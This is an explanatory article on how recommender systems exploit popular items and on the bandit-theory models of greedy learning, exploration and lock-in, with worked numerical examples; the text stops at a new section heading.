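# Recommender systems that exploit what is already popular: effects on discovery and diversity

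## What it means for a recommender to exploit what it knows

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. The items might be films on Netflix, products on Amazon or posts in a social network's feed. Most of these systems use records of what people clicked, watched or bought to estimate how each person would respond to each item, then show the items with the highest estimates.

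A recommender that shows only items it already rates highly collects data only about those items, so its estimates for everything else do not improve. Critics argue that this entrenches established items, hides good new ones and narrows what people see. Others reply that popular items are often popular for good reasons, and that personal recommendations lead people to things they would never have found alone. The two sides often have different systems and different kinds of variety in mind, so it helps to begin with how a recommender works.

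### From the catalogue to the screen

A large platform cannot run its most accurate model over the whole catalogue each time someone opens the app, because that would take too long. Companies therefore split the work into stages, as Zou and Sun explain in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025). A fast first stage, called retrieval or recall, gathers candidates. Slower, more accurate models then rank a shrinking list. On the Google short-video platform that Su, Wang and colleagues studied in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), retrieval cuts billions of videos to hundreds, a ranking model scores those, and a last stage arranges the page for variety and business goals.

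The social network X has published much of its code, which makes its "For You" feed an easy example to follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the 2025 release. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that it finds through models of the user's interests. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post: that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. In the notes to a newer release, X (2026) gives the formula that turns such predictions into a single number:

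score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a weight that X chooses, positive for actions such as liking or sharing and negative for blocking or reporting. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

The weights determine what counts as value, and the 2025 release does not include the ones X uses. Bekavac and Mayer cite documentation from 2023 in which a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. If only likes and replies counted, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.20 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.254. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32, so it would rank higher even though fewer people would like it. A recommender exploits the company's measure of a good response, which may not match what the user would call worthwhile.

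Recommenders collect training data from the items they show. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains that each time a user sees an item, the system stores the features of the user and the item, along with what the user did, as a training sample. An item that nobody sees produces no sample, not even one showing that a user declined it. Recommendations shape the choices that train the next model, which then makes new recommendations. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

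An item without data can drop out at any stage, and some never reach retrieval. According to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest, where users save images and products as "pins", receives too many uploads each day to index and test them all, so its engineers select the new pins that look most promising.

New items are hard to score at the retrieval stage. Many systems describe each user and item by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and score a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, as *Let It Go?* (2025) explains. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) score 0.75. The film's numbers come from training on past viewings, so a new film has no trained vector to multiply. For methods that learn only from past interactions, *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) calls the vector of such an item "either undefined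 or poorly estimated". Engineers call this difficulty the cold-start problem, and it also affects new users.

Later stages of a recommender cannot recover an item that is missing from the list of candidates they reorder. *Decision4Rec* (2026) checked whether a trained recommender's top 30 candidates included the item that each user went on to choose. They did for only 11.9% to 23.4% of users, depending on the domain.

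A new item that passes retrieval is then scored by a ranking model that relies on past engagement. Gudmundsson and colleagues explain that past engagement predicts future engagement so well that a naive model depends on it too heavily, and so rates new items too low and old ones too high. On the page that shows pins related to the one a user is viewing, they found that retrieval returned new pins at about the same rate as old ones, but most then ranked too low to appear. On the search page, the losses began at retrieval, although a broader search showed that relevant new pins existed. Even the few responses that a new item does collect may have little effect on the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* that models usually ignore such small numbers of labels, which end up as noise in training.

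Platforms can still recommend new items because they also match items to people by text, image or creator, and these features are available as soon as an item is uploaded. Matching by creator helps new uploads reach people who already follow the creator, but it doesn't help a creator nobody follows yet. At X, the 48-hour limit prevents any post from staying at the top of the feed for long, so any lasting advantage would belong to accounts rather than individual posts.

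### Exploiting and exploring

A recommender exploits when it shows the item with the highest estimated value based on current data. It explores when it shows an item whose value is uncertain, partly to learn about it. A greedy algorithm always exploits and is not designed to explore.

Two formulas from Pinterest's system show the difference, with invented numbers. The first estimates how often people respond to a pin:

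estimate = (αN + e) / (N + n)

Here α is the response rate that a model predicts from the content alone, N is the number of showings that the prediction counts as, n is the number of actual showings and e is the number of responses. Suppose an established pin has a response rate of 5% after 10,000 showings. A new pin starts from the same 5%, with N at 100, and gets no response in its first 20 showings. Its estimate falls to 5/120, or 4.2%. A greedy algorithm now keeps showing the established pin, and the new pin gets no more showings that could change its estimate. Yet a pin that 8% of viewers would respond to has almost a one-in-five chance of getting no response in 20 showings.

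The second formula adds a bonus for uncertainty:

bonus = a / √(1 + b × showings)

Set a to 2 percentage points and b to 0.01. The new pin's bonus is 1.8 points, which lifts it to 6.0%. The established pin gets 0.2 points and stands at 5.2%, so the new pin goes on the screen. If its true rate is 8%, its estimate will on average have climbed to nearly 7% by the 300th showing, and it no longer needs the bonus. If its true rate is 3%, then by about the 100th showing its estimate has sunk to 3.7% and its bonus to 1.4 points, and the established pin takes over again. (Pinterest applies the two formulas at different stages: the estimate helps to choose which new pins to test, and the bonus acts in the ranking.)

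Theorists have proved that exploring methods of this kind lose less over time than greedy ones, though Su and colleagues point out that the proofs may not apply to a real platform, where feedback is noisy and late. Exploration also has an immediate drawback, because each showing of the doubtful pin takes the place of one that looked better.

A platform can also explore by reserving space in its feed. Wang, Lu and colleagues at Google set aside one position for uploads that were new or had few responses, and filled the others using the ordinary ranking. Once an upload had collected enough responses, it had to compete in that ranking for a place. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* that a system built to find the best item for each user can show a new item to a poor first audience, which hampers its later spread.

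Su and colleagues distinguish item exploration, which recommends new and little-seen items, from user exploration, which introduces people to things outside their habits. A platform can do a lot of one without doing the other. Recommending an unknown jazz trio to a jazz listener is item exploration, while recommending a famous flamenco record to the same listener is user exploration.

### Charts, personal rankings and popularity bias

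A popularity chart is the simplest way to exploit what is known. It ranks items by total plays or sales and shows everyone the same top items. Because it uses totals rather than rates, it favors items that have been shown more as well as items that people like more. A song that 10,000 people played out of a million who saw it ranks above one that 500 people played out of 5,000, although people who saw the second song were ten times as likely to play it.

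A personalised ranker that never explores also exploits, but it exploits what it has inferred about one person. Suppose a jazz listener and a metal listener use both a popularity chart and a personalised ranker. The chart gives them the same hits, so plays across the service concentrate on a few songs, but each listener hears something outside their usual taste. The personalised ranker gives one of them jazz and the other metal, so each person's listening may narrow while the service as a whole plays a wider range of songs. "It only shows what is already popular" and "it only shows me more of the same" are therefore close to opposite complaints, and a change that fixes one can make the other worse.

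A ranker that explores sometimes shows items other than its best guess, whether that guess comes from a popularity chart or from personal predictions. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a platform does this. Bekavac and Mayer found an option in X's released code for adding random noise to the ranking, but the release does not include the settings X uses.

In practice, personal rankings partly resemble the chart, because personalised rankers tend to favour popular items. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found no agreed definition of this bias. Some researchers count any emphasis on popular items, while others count only emphasis beyond what the items' popularity would warrant. For questions about discovery, the most useful definition is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own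 tastes would justify, because some songs appeal to more people and no sensible recommender would give every song an equal share.

The bias towards popular items has ordinary causes. A "frequently bought together" rule needs many joint purchases to become reliable, and most of those involve popular products. A common accuracy score averages over all users, so an algorithm can score well by serving the majority. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) sorted the users of a film dataset by their interest in popular films and found that many personalised algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to people who preferred obscure ones.

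Klimashevskaia and colleagues stress that popular recommendations are sometimes the right ones. Popular items are a reasonable first guess for a new user about whom nothing is known, and a list made up entirely of obscure items can put people off. The reviewers also complain that most papers in their field assume recommending popular items is harmful without asking whom it harms in a given application.

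### Filter bubbles and blockbusters

The fear that personalisation narrows what people see got its name from the activist Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* appeared in 2011. In the extract in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, Pariser describes websites as prediction engines that together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". People have always picked media that suited them, but Pariser thought filter bubbles were different because each person is alone in one, cannot see its edges and never chose to enter it. Someone who turns on a partisan news channel, by contrast, knows what they are getting. A filter bubble is therefore a narrowing caused by personalisation, whereas *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) describes an echo chamber as one in which people seek out the like-minded themselves. Many writers use the two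 terms interchangeably. Pariser worried most about news and public life, though the evidence on political viewpoints is a separate subject.

Pariser gave an example of exploitation in the interview The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He called Netflix's mathematics "conservative" because it favors a film that the viewer will rate four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. For a single evening, that is good advice, since the riskier film averages three stars. The risk makes sense only if the result informs later choices. If the risky film belongs to a genre the viewer has never tried, and the viewer would feel the same about the rest of the genre, the trial loses one star on average. But half the time it opens up a supply of five-star films, each a star better than the safe option, so the average gain is half a star per later evening. Two later evenings make up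 for the average loss. A greedy algorithm leaves these later gains out of its calculation.

In 2004 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued that online shops could stock so many obscure titles that their combined sales, the "long tail" of the sales chart, would eventually overtake those of the bestsellers. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School disagreed. Her Harvard Business Review article *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008) set out the opposing view of the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook, who wrote *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). She tested Anderson's idea on more than 32 million plays from the music service Rhapsody, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale*. Her later book, reviewed in the New Statesman (2014), concludes that digital technologies "foster concentration and a winner-takes-all dynamic". Sales and listening records cannot isolate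 the effect of recommenders, because storage costs, search and marketing all changed in the same years.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, applied the argument to recommenders. Some people believed that recommenders help consumers discover new products and so spread sales more widely, while others believed that they reinforce whatever already sells. Fleder and Hosanagar set out to reconcile these two beliefs, which are more compatible than they seem.

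### Four claims

The general concern contains four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Good items stay undiscovered. They would do well if people saw them, and people do not see them. To test this, a platform can guarantee unknown items some showings and count how many succeed afterwards. Google's engineers call the result the discoverable corpus: the number of items that pass a set number of positive interactions after their exploration period has ended.
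2. Exploitation entrenches incumbents. Leading items or creators stay ahead because of their past exposure, and would lose ground if everyone started level.
3. Each user's consumption narrows over time, and would narrow less under another system.
4. People end up worse off, whether they are users who enjoy less of what they find or creators who give up.

*Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), the summary of an industry talk, attributes several of these problems to a single feedback loop that leaves little-known items undiscovered and keeps users with what they already know. But the problems don't always occur together. Someone who listens only to Baroque music may be content. A catalogue can have entrenched leaders and no hidden gems, if the leaders really are the best things in it. And a service can bury thousands of good songs without its listeners noticing any loss, if enough good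 ones remain.

Every claim about a recommender's effect on diversity also needs a comparison. A personalised ranker may concentrate plays more than one that explores but less than a popularity chart, so whether it reduces diversity depends on which of them it is compared with.

### Measuring concentration and variety

Two numbers recur in this research. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between items. For n items with plays x₁ to xₙ and an average of x̄ plays per item,

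G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In words: take the difference between every item and every other, counting each pair in both directions, add up, and divide by 2n²x̄. The Gini is 0 when all items get equal plays and approaches 1 when one item out of very many takes everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of squared market shares:

HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is item i's share of all plays.

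If four songs have 7, 1, 1 and 1 plays, the average is 2.5. The hit differs from each of the other three songs by 6 plays, and those three have equal plays, so the double sum is 2 × 18 = 36 and the Gini is 36 / (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.45. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to an HHI of 0.52. If the plays are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the double sum is 20, the Gini is 0.25 and the HHI is 0.30.

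Items that nobody plays affect the Gini but not the HHI. Adding four such songs to the 4, 3, 2, 1 catalogue raises the Gini from 0.25 to 0.63 but leaves the HHI at 0.30, because a share of zero adds nothing to it. A study that computes the Gini only over items with at least one play therefore leaves out the items that the first claim is about. Neither measure depends on which song is on top. If the hit changes every week but always gets 7 plays out of 10, both measures stay the same, so evidence for entrenchment must include some measure of turnover.

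Both numbers measure collective diversity, which is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one user plays only song A, another only B and a third only C. A recommender then leads all three to split their plays equally between C and D. Each user now plays two songs instead of one, but the number of songs played across the service has fallen from three to two. Calculated over all four songs before and after the change, the Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and the HHI from 0.33 to 0.50. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* describes the same pattern in commerce, where recommenders can push each person towards new products while pushing similar people towards the same ones.

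The example also shows why a filter bubble needs its own measure. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, define the filter bubble effect as the ratio of the differences between users' average consumption to the variety within each user's own consumption. Before the switch, the three users had nothing in common and each had no variety, which is the extreme case of a bubble. After it, they all play the same two songs, so the ratio is zero and the bubble is gone, but nobody plays A or B anymore.

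## Mathematical models of learning without exploration

The new pin in the earlier example disappeared after 20 unlucky showings, although it might have been better than the pin that beat it. To find out how often this happens and how much it worsens recommendations, mathematicians model a recommender as a program that repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives the result only for the option it chose. The model omits most of a platform's complexity, but with it mathematicians can prove which rules get stuck on a worse option.

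### Bandits and regret

This problem is called the multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) traces the first interest in the problem to medical trials, where doctors wanted useful data with the least harm to patients. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses a news site as an example. Each time a reader arrives, the site picks a headline and records 1 for a click and 0 for no click, but it gets no data on the headlines it didn't show.

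In the basic version there are K options, called arms, and T rounds, one for each user. Arm a has an average reward μₐ that never changes and that nobody knows at the start. Regret measures what the algorithm loses by not knowing the best arm in advance:

R(T) = T × μ* − E[Σₜ μ(aₜ)]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, aₜ is the arm the algorithm picks in round t, and E is the average over chance. If regret grows in proportion to T, the algorithm keeps losing the same amount per user forever. If it grows more slowly than T, the loss per user shrinks towards zero, and theorists treat this as the least that a useful algorithm should achieve. The best algorithms have a regret of O(log T), meaning at most some constant times log T, when there is a fixed gap between the best arm and the rest.

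The greedy algorithm tries each arm at least once, then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. It also describes people who read every review of two products and buy the one with the better average rating, so results about it apply to groups of shoppers as well as to software.

### How a better item disappears

Suppose 50% of viewers like film A and 60% like film B, and a greedy algorithm has shown each film once. There is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance that the first viewer of A liked it and the first viewer of B disliked it. In that case, B's average is zero, while A's average may fall but can never reach zero because A already has one like. The algorithm therefore never shows B again.

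From then on, the service loses an average of 0.1 likes per viewer. Over a million viewers, it loses 100,000 likes, which is an expected loss of 20,000 given the 20% chance that this happens. The service can also lose B if both first viewers dislike what they see, which has a 20% chance too. Both averages are then zero, and whichever film gets the first like is shown to every later viewer. If ties are broken at random, A gets that like 45% of the time, which adds 9 percentage points to the chance of losing B.

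Testing each film on more people first reduces the chance that B gets no likes while A gets at least one. With five trials each, that chance is about 1%, because B gets no likes with probability 0.4⁵ and A almost always gets at least one. With 20 trials each, it is about one in 90 million.

This can happen even if B sometimes succeeds, as long as B's average starts low enough that A's average never falls to that level. The table shows the cases for five trials each.

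| B's likes in five trials | Chance of this start | Chance that A's average stays higher forever | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 97% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 80% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 34% | 7.9% |
| 3 or more | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 15%. Going from one trial to five therefore cuts the chance that B never appears again from 20% to 15%, not to 1%. Most of that 15% comes from cases where B starts with one or two likes out of five, which is fairly common for a film that 60% of people enjoy.

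### How likely failure is in general

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that this pattern is general. Although the chance of an unbroken run of failures shrinks exponentially with N₀, the number of initial trials of each arm, they showed that a greedy algorithm's chance of never choosing the better arm again is at least a constant divided by √N₀, as long as the gap between the arms is smaller than roughly 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the number of trials only halves this minimum. For two films that differ by 10 percentage points, the condition holds up to about 100 trials each, after which the initial data begin to settle which film is better.

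Their main theorem covers a much wider range of behaviour. Each user gives each arm a score somewhere in the interval

average so far ± √(η / n)

where n is the number of times anyone has tried the arm, and then picks the arm with the higher score. Banihashem and colleagues call such users η-confident. With η = 0 the score is simply the average, and the users together behave like the greedy algorithm. With η = 1 and 100 trials, the score can lie up to 10 percentage points on either side of the average. One user may be optimistic and the next pessimistic, some may prefer recent reviews, and others may choose partly at random, as long as the scores stay within the interval.

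For any mixture of such users, the probability that nobody picks the better arm after the initial trials is at least e^(−O(η)), ignoring the dependence on N₀. Regret is at least this probability times the gap times T, so it grows in proportion to the number of users. When there are few initial trials, a limited number of users may still pick the better arm before the rest abandon it. Slivkins gives a minimum regret for algorithms that do reasonably well on every such problem. For films A and B and a million viewers, this minimum is about 33 likes, while the greedy algorithm loses 20,000 or more on average.

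The proof combines two independent chance events. First, the better arm's initial average falls below a level slightly under the worse arm's true rate. This has a fair chance of happening if the arms are close, because an average of N₀ trials typically misses the true rate by about 1/√N₀. Second, the worse arm's average never drops below a slightly higher level while the process runs. The probability of this is proportional to the distance between that level and the arm's true rate. If both events occur, the better arm's score always stays below the other's, and nobody picks it. For greedy users, the distance is about 1/√N₀, so the probability of this failure is too. Users with a larger η give up on an arm only when the two levels are further apart, which makes failure exponentially less likely but still possible.

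With more than two arms, failure can become more likely. If one item is best and many others are slightly worse, the bound on the probability of failure rises with the number of slightly worse items, up to one half, because any of them can stay ahead of the best one.

A related result covers items that look worse before anyone has tried them, as many new uploads do. Suppose users expect A to please 55% of people and B 45%, and that such expectations are right on average. Banihashem and colleagues proved that with probability at least 10%, the difference between the two expectations, nobody ever tries B. Users' estimate of A's lead starts at 0.10 and changes with each review, but its expected value stays at 0.10. They try B only if the estimate falls to zero or below, and the estimate can never exceed 1. If the probability of their trying B were above 90%, the expected value would have to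 end below 0.10, which is impossible. Under mild conditions, B is the better choice in some of the cases where nobody tries it, and average regret again grows in proportion to T.

The same researchers found that pessimists, even extreme ones, fail about as often as greedy users, but that a few optimists help a great deal. An optimist scores each arm at the top of its interval. Arms with few trials have wide intervals, so optimists keep returning to the neglected arm. Because their results are public, everyone else's intervals for the better arm become narrow and accurate once it has enough trials, and even the pessimists switch to it. If optimists make up 5% of users, collecting those trials takes about 20 times as many arrivals as it would if everyone were an optimist, but the crowd needs to collect them only once. For a recommender, this suggests that exploring on a small share of visits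 could protect the rest.

### Three ways to avoid the trap

The simplest exploring algorithm is ε-greedy. With probability ε it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average. Suppose ε is 10% and the start is unlucky, so that A has one like from one showing and B has none. Half of the random picks go to B, so about 50 of the next 1,000 viewers see it. By then B's average will probably be close to 60%, and B becomes the algorithm's usual pick. But the algorithm goes on showing A to 5% of viewers forever, which loses about 5,000 likes per million viewers. The usual fix is to shrink ε over time. Slivkins describes a schedule of 1/∛t, which makes ε 10% at the thousandth viewer and 1% at the millionth. In the worst case, regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3).

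An upper confidence bound algorithm avoids fixed shares of random picks. A standard version, UCB1, scores each arm as

average so far + √(2 ln T / n)

and picks the highest score. For 1,000 viewers, an arm with one trial gets a bonus of 3.72, so after the unlucky start A scores 4.72 and B 3.72. The algorithm shows A again. Even if the second viewer likes it, A's bonus falls to 2.63 and its score to 3.63, so B gets the next showing. In the long run, B's score almost always stays above its true rate of 60%. A can then win a showing only if its own score reaches 60% too, and when A's average is 50%, this takes a bonus of at least 10 percentage points. With a million viewers, A loses that much bonus after about 2,800 showings. UCB1 is an extreme optimist, in effect, with an η that grows with log T, and the theorem about η-confident users explains why it has to be. Pinterest's uncertainty bonus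 also shrinks with the square root of showings, but it does not grow with the size of the audience. In the model, a bonus of that kind makes lock-in rarer without ruling it out.

Thompson sampling chooses arms at random, with probabilities that depend on the evidence so far. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the arm's true rate. Each time a user arrives, it draws one value from each distribution and shows the arm with the higher value. If the algorithm initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, B still has a one-in-six chance of being shown next after the unlucky start. If A then gets five likes from ten more showings, its distribution moves down towards 50%, and B's chance rises to 23%. An arm's chance of being shown becomes very small only after many trials have made its distribution both narrow and low. Exploration systems for large neural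 networks, such as the neural linear bandit, build on the same ideas.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling both achieve regret of O(log T) for a fixed gap and roughly √T in the worst case. They do better than ε-greedy because they stop testing an arm once the evidence against it is strong, whereas ε-greedy tests good and bad arms equally often. None of the three is designed to produce variety. In this model, exploration prevents the worse film from getting most of the views, but once the algorithms have identified B as better, they show it to almost everyone.

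### When greedy learning works

A greedy algorithm can do well when users differ. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives information about the user or the options, called the context, before each choice. In the linear case, which is the best studied, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. If users vary enough, the greedy choice changes from one user to the next, so the algorithm gathers varied data without deliberate exploration. For example, a film service that always shows each user the film with the highest predicted rating will still show comedies to some people and thrillers to others.

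*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a setting where an adversary chooses the contexts and a little random noise is then added to each. With the noise, the greedy algorithm's regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. If all options share one set of weights, the algorithm needs no initial data, because showing any option gives information about all of them. If each option has its own weights, the algorithm needs a "warm start" of initial trials of each option. Without enough of these trials, regret can grow in proportion to T even with the noise. This second case looks much like the cold-start problem.

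Two other papers also found conditions under which the greedy algorithm learns well. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers two options with separate weights. It shows that the greedy algorithm learns at the best possible rate if, however a line divides the users into two groups, the users in each group still vary in every feature. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that with shared weights and noisy contexts, the greedy algorithm nearly matches the best algorithm for each particular problem, because its data are rich enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm, only somewhat more slowly.

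A company can't always tell in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, which begins greedily, checks whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and starts to explore only if they aren't. They also report a test by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. This is strong evidence that exploration is often unnecessary in practice, though the datasets came from fields such as medicine, language and sensor readings, not from a recommender training on its own choices.

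A very large catalogue can also help the greedy algorithm. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) considers problems with at least √T arms, where T is the number of users, or 1,000 items for a million users. If the items' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 50 of the 1,000 have rates above 0.95. The greedy algorithm stays with an item until its average falls below another's. It will probably drop some of the 50 through bad luck, but with so many of them, it is very likely to settle on one. By contrast, UCB1 uses a large part of its million users to rule out mediocre items. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the same explanation.

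Bayati and colleagues found in simulations that a greedy algorithm performed best when it was restricted to a random subset of the items. They proved that its regret grows at the best possible rate when each reward is either a like or a dislike. The guarantee depends on how common excellent items are, so it is weaker for a catalogue with only a few excellent titles among thousands.

Here the algorithm has settled on one of about 50 excellent items and does not recommend the rest, many of which it never tried. Viewers lose very little, but the creators of the other items lose a great deal, and regret does not include creators' losses.

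Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy learning succeeds, for any problem with a finite list of possible reward patterns. The answer depends on whether the list contains what they call a decoy. Suppose 50% of people like A and 60% like B, but the list also includes a pattern in which 50% like A and 40% like B. An algorithm that shows only A will measure 50% under either pattern, so no amount of data about A can reveal that B is better. The second pattern is therefore a decoy for the first. If the list included only patterns in which the two rates add up to 110%, learning that A's rate is 50% would reveal that B's is 60%, and the algorithm would switch to B.

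Slivkins and colleagues proved that if there is no decoy, the greedy algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically, whatever the initial data. If there is one, then for some initial data the algorithm has a positive chance of staying with the wrong arm forever. In bandits without contexts, almost all problems have decoys when rewards are linear or polynomial, or when similar items merely have similar rewards. Contextual bandits with linear rewards have no decoys if the contexts are varied enough, but almost all contextual problems have them if rewards only have to change smoothly with the context. Greedy learning therefore seems to need both varied users and a reward formula simple enough for the algorithm to draw conclusions about items far from those it has shown.

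On problems where greedy learning can fail, the guaranteed minimum probability of failure can be extremely small, so the risk may not matter in practice. The problems where greedy learning succeeds are so easy that any sensible algorithm would also succeed.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

Exploration puts the person who receives the doubtful item at a disadvantage and benefits people who come later. Suppose item A pleases 50% of viewers, while item B has a 20% chance of pleasing 60% but on average pleases only 45%. Showing B instead of A to 100 people produces about five fewer likes in total. If a million people come afterwards, the expected gain is 20% × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 likes. Yet each of the 100 would do better to let someone else go first. Economists call something that benefits everyone but that each person would rather leave others to provide a public good.

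Kannan and colleagues point out that exploration can raise a question of fairness. In a medical trial, it may be wrong to give a patient a treatment that looks worse in order to help future patients. On a film service, a viewer may enjoy a film less, but the company gains overall because it serves both current and future viewers. Slivkins and colleagues note that companies still have reasons to hold back from exploring. Exploration makes a system more complex and requires engineering support and wide agreement within the company, and users can ignore a suggestion and choose whatever has the best reviews.

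People explore for their own benefit when they expect to choose again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make a few choices in a row, see the full record of earlier users and plan the best sequence for themselves. Even with this exploration, the crowd fails to learn which option is best with positive probability, whatever its prior beliefs, and average regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

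The reason is that a user with three choices will not start with an item that would look worse than its rival even after two successes. Suppose people at first consider every success rate equally likely, and B then fails six times in a row. They will expect it to please one person in eight. Two successes would raise this only to 30%, so if A stands near 50%, no later user has a reason to begin with B. The guaranteed minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer. The main theorem also assumes that each choice takes a small amount of effort. One exception is when results involve no luck and users care only about the better of two tries. The first user then tries both items, and everyone knows how good each one is.

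### Persuading people to explore

If people explore too little by themselves, a platform may be able to persuade them to explore more, because it knows more than any one of them. It does this by choosing what to tell them, without paying or forcing them. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) and *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) began the study of this idea, now called incentivised exploration.

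An example with two restaurants, where one visit reveals a restaurant's exact quality, shows the mechanism. The first restaurant's quality is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8, an average of 6. The second's is equally likely to be 2 or 9, an average of 5.5. The first diner goes to the first restaurant and finds that its quality is, say, 6. If the review is public, every later diner compares 6 with 5.5 and goes there too. Nobody tries the second restaurant, although there is a 50% chance that its quality is 9.

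Now suppose the platform keeps the review private. It announces in advance that it will send the second diner to the second restaurant if the first scored 4 or 6, and to the first if it scored 8. A diner sent to the second restaurant can work out that the first scored 4 or 6, an average of 5. The second is expected to score 5.5, so following the advice makes sense. If the first actually scored 6, this diner has explored without knowing it and gives up half a point on average. The platform then knows the quality of both restaurants and can send later diners to the better one, which in this case raises their average from 6 to 7.5.

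Slivkins stresses that the method works only if the platform withholds some of what it knows. Diners must also understand the policy, and the platform must keep to it. Immorlica and colleagues devised a less demanding method, which shows each user the reviews of a selected group of earlier users. People in different groups see different evidence and so choose differently, and Raghavan and colleagues report that the resulting regret is close to the best that any algorithm can achieve. Other economists have studied plain payments, such as discounts for trying an untested product.

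### How this differs from herding

A popular item can also stay ahead through herding, which Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. In a simple example, each diner has a private tip about which of two restaurants is better, and each tip is right 70% of the time. Diners see where earlier diners went but do not hear their tips or learn whether they enjoyed the meal. With probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, the first two diners both have wrong tips and pick the worse restaurant. The third diner concludes that two tips favoured that restaurant and picks it too, even if their own tip favoured the other one. Every later diner is in the same position, because choices from the third onward reveal nothing about the diners' tips. Economists call this an information cascade.

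In a cascade, the diners together have the information they need. If they all published their tips, they would soon see that about 70% favoured the better restaurant. In the bandit model, everybody publishes everything and the crowd still fails, because the missing information does not exist until someone tries the neglected item. Banihashem and colleagues likewise note that a planner who knew everything the diners know would only need to exploit in the herding model, but would also have to explore in theirs. Publishing more information can therefore correct a cascade. In the restaurant example above, however, the platform got people to explore by publishing less.

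Real services mix the two problems. A download counter, like the one in the Music Lab experiment, shows what people chose but not how much they liked it, so it is closer to herding. A page of detailed reviews is closer to the bandit model.

### Which assumptions fit real platforms

The bandit model's central assumption, that the system receives responses only to the items it shows, fits recommenders well, as does the idea that new items start at a disadvantage. The worked example gives A and B equal trials, so it is more favorable to new items than most platforms are.

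Other features of real platforms make permanent lock-in less likely than the simplest model implies. Users vary widely, and the system can learn something about items it has never shown from their text, images and creators' records. Both conditions help greedy learning, but the favourable theorems mostly require linear rewards, and modern ranking models are large neural networks, so the theorems don't establish whether a particular platform needs to explore. A feed also shows many items at once, so a post in tenth place still collects some responses. People also find items through search and friends, which gives the system data beyond the responses to its own recommendations.

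The basic model also assumes that the options never change, whereas posts on X drop out after 48 hours. A good post that has bad luck in its first hours loses much of its total audience. The short life of posts limits the winner's advantage, but it also leaves little time to correct a mistake. Real catalogues are large, so the work of Bayati and colleagues fits them better than the two-film example does. The bounds of Banihashem and colleagues contain unspecified constants that depend on keeping response rates away from 0% and 100%. On many platforms only a few percent of people respond to an item, so the formulas do not give exact failure rates for a real service.

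All these models also treat tastes and items as given. In the models, viewers like B at the same rate whether or not they have spent a year watching A, and the makers of B keep producing films even when nobody watches them.

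## Models of how users and producers respond

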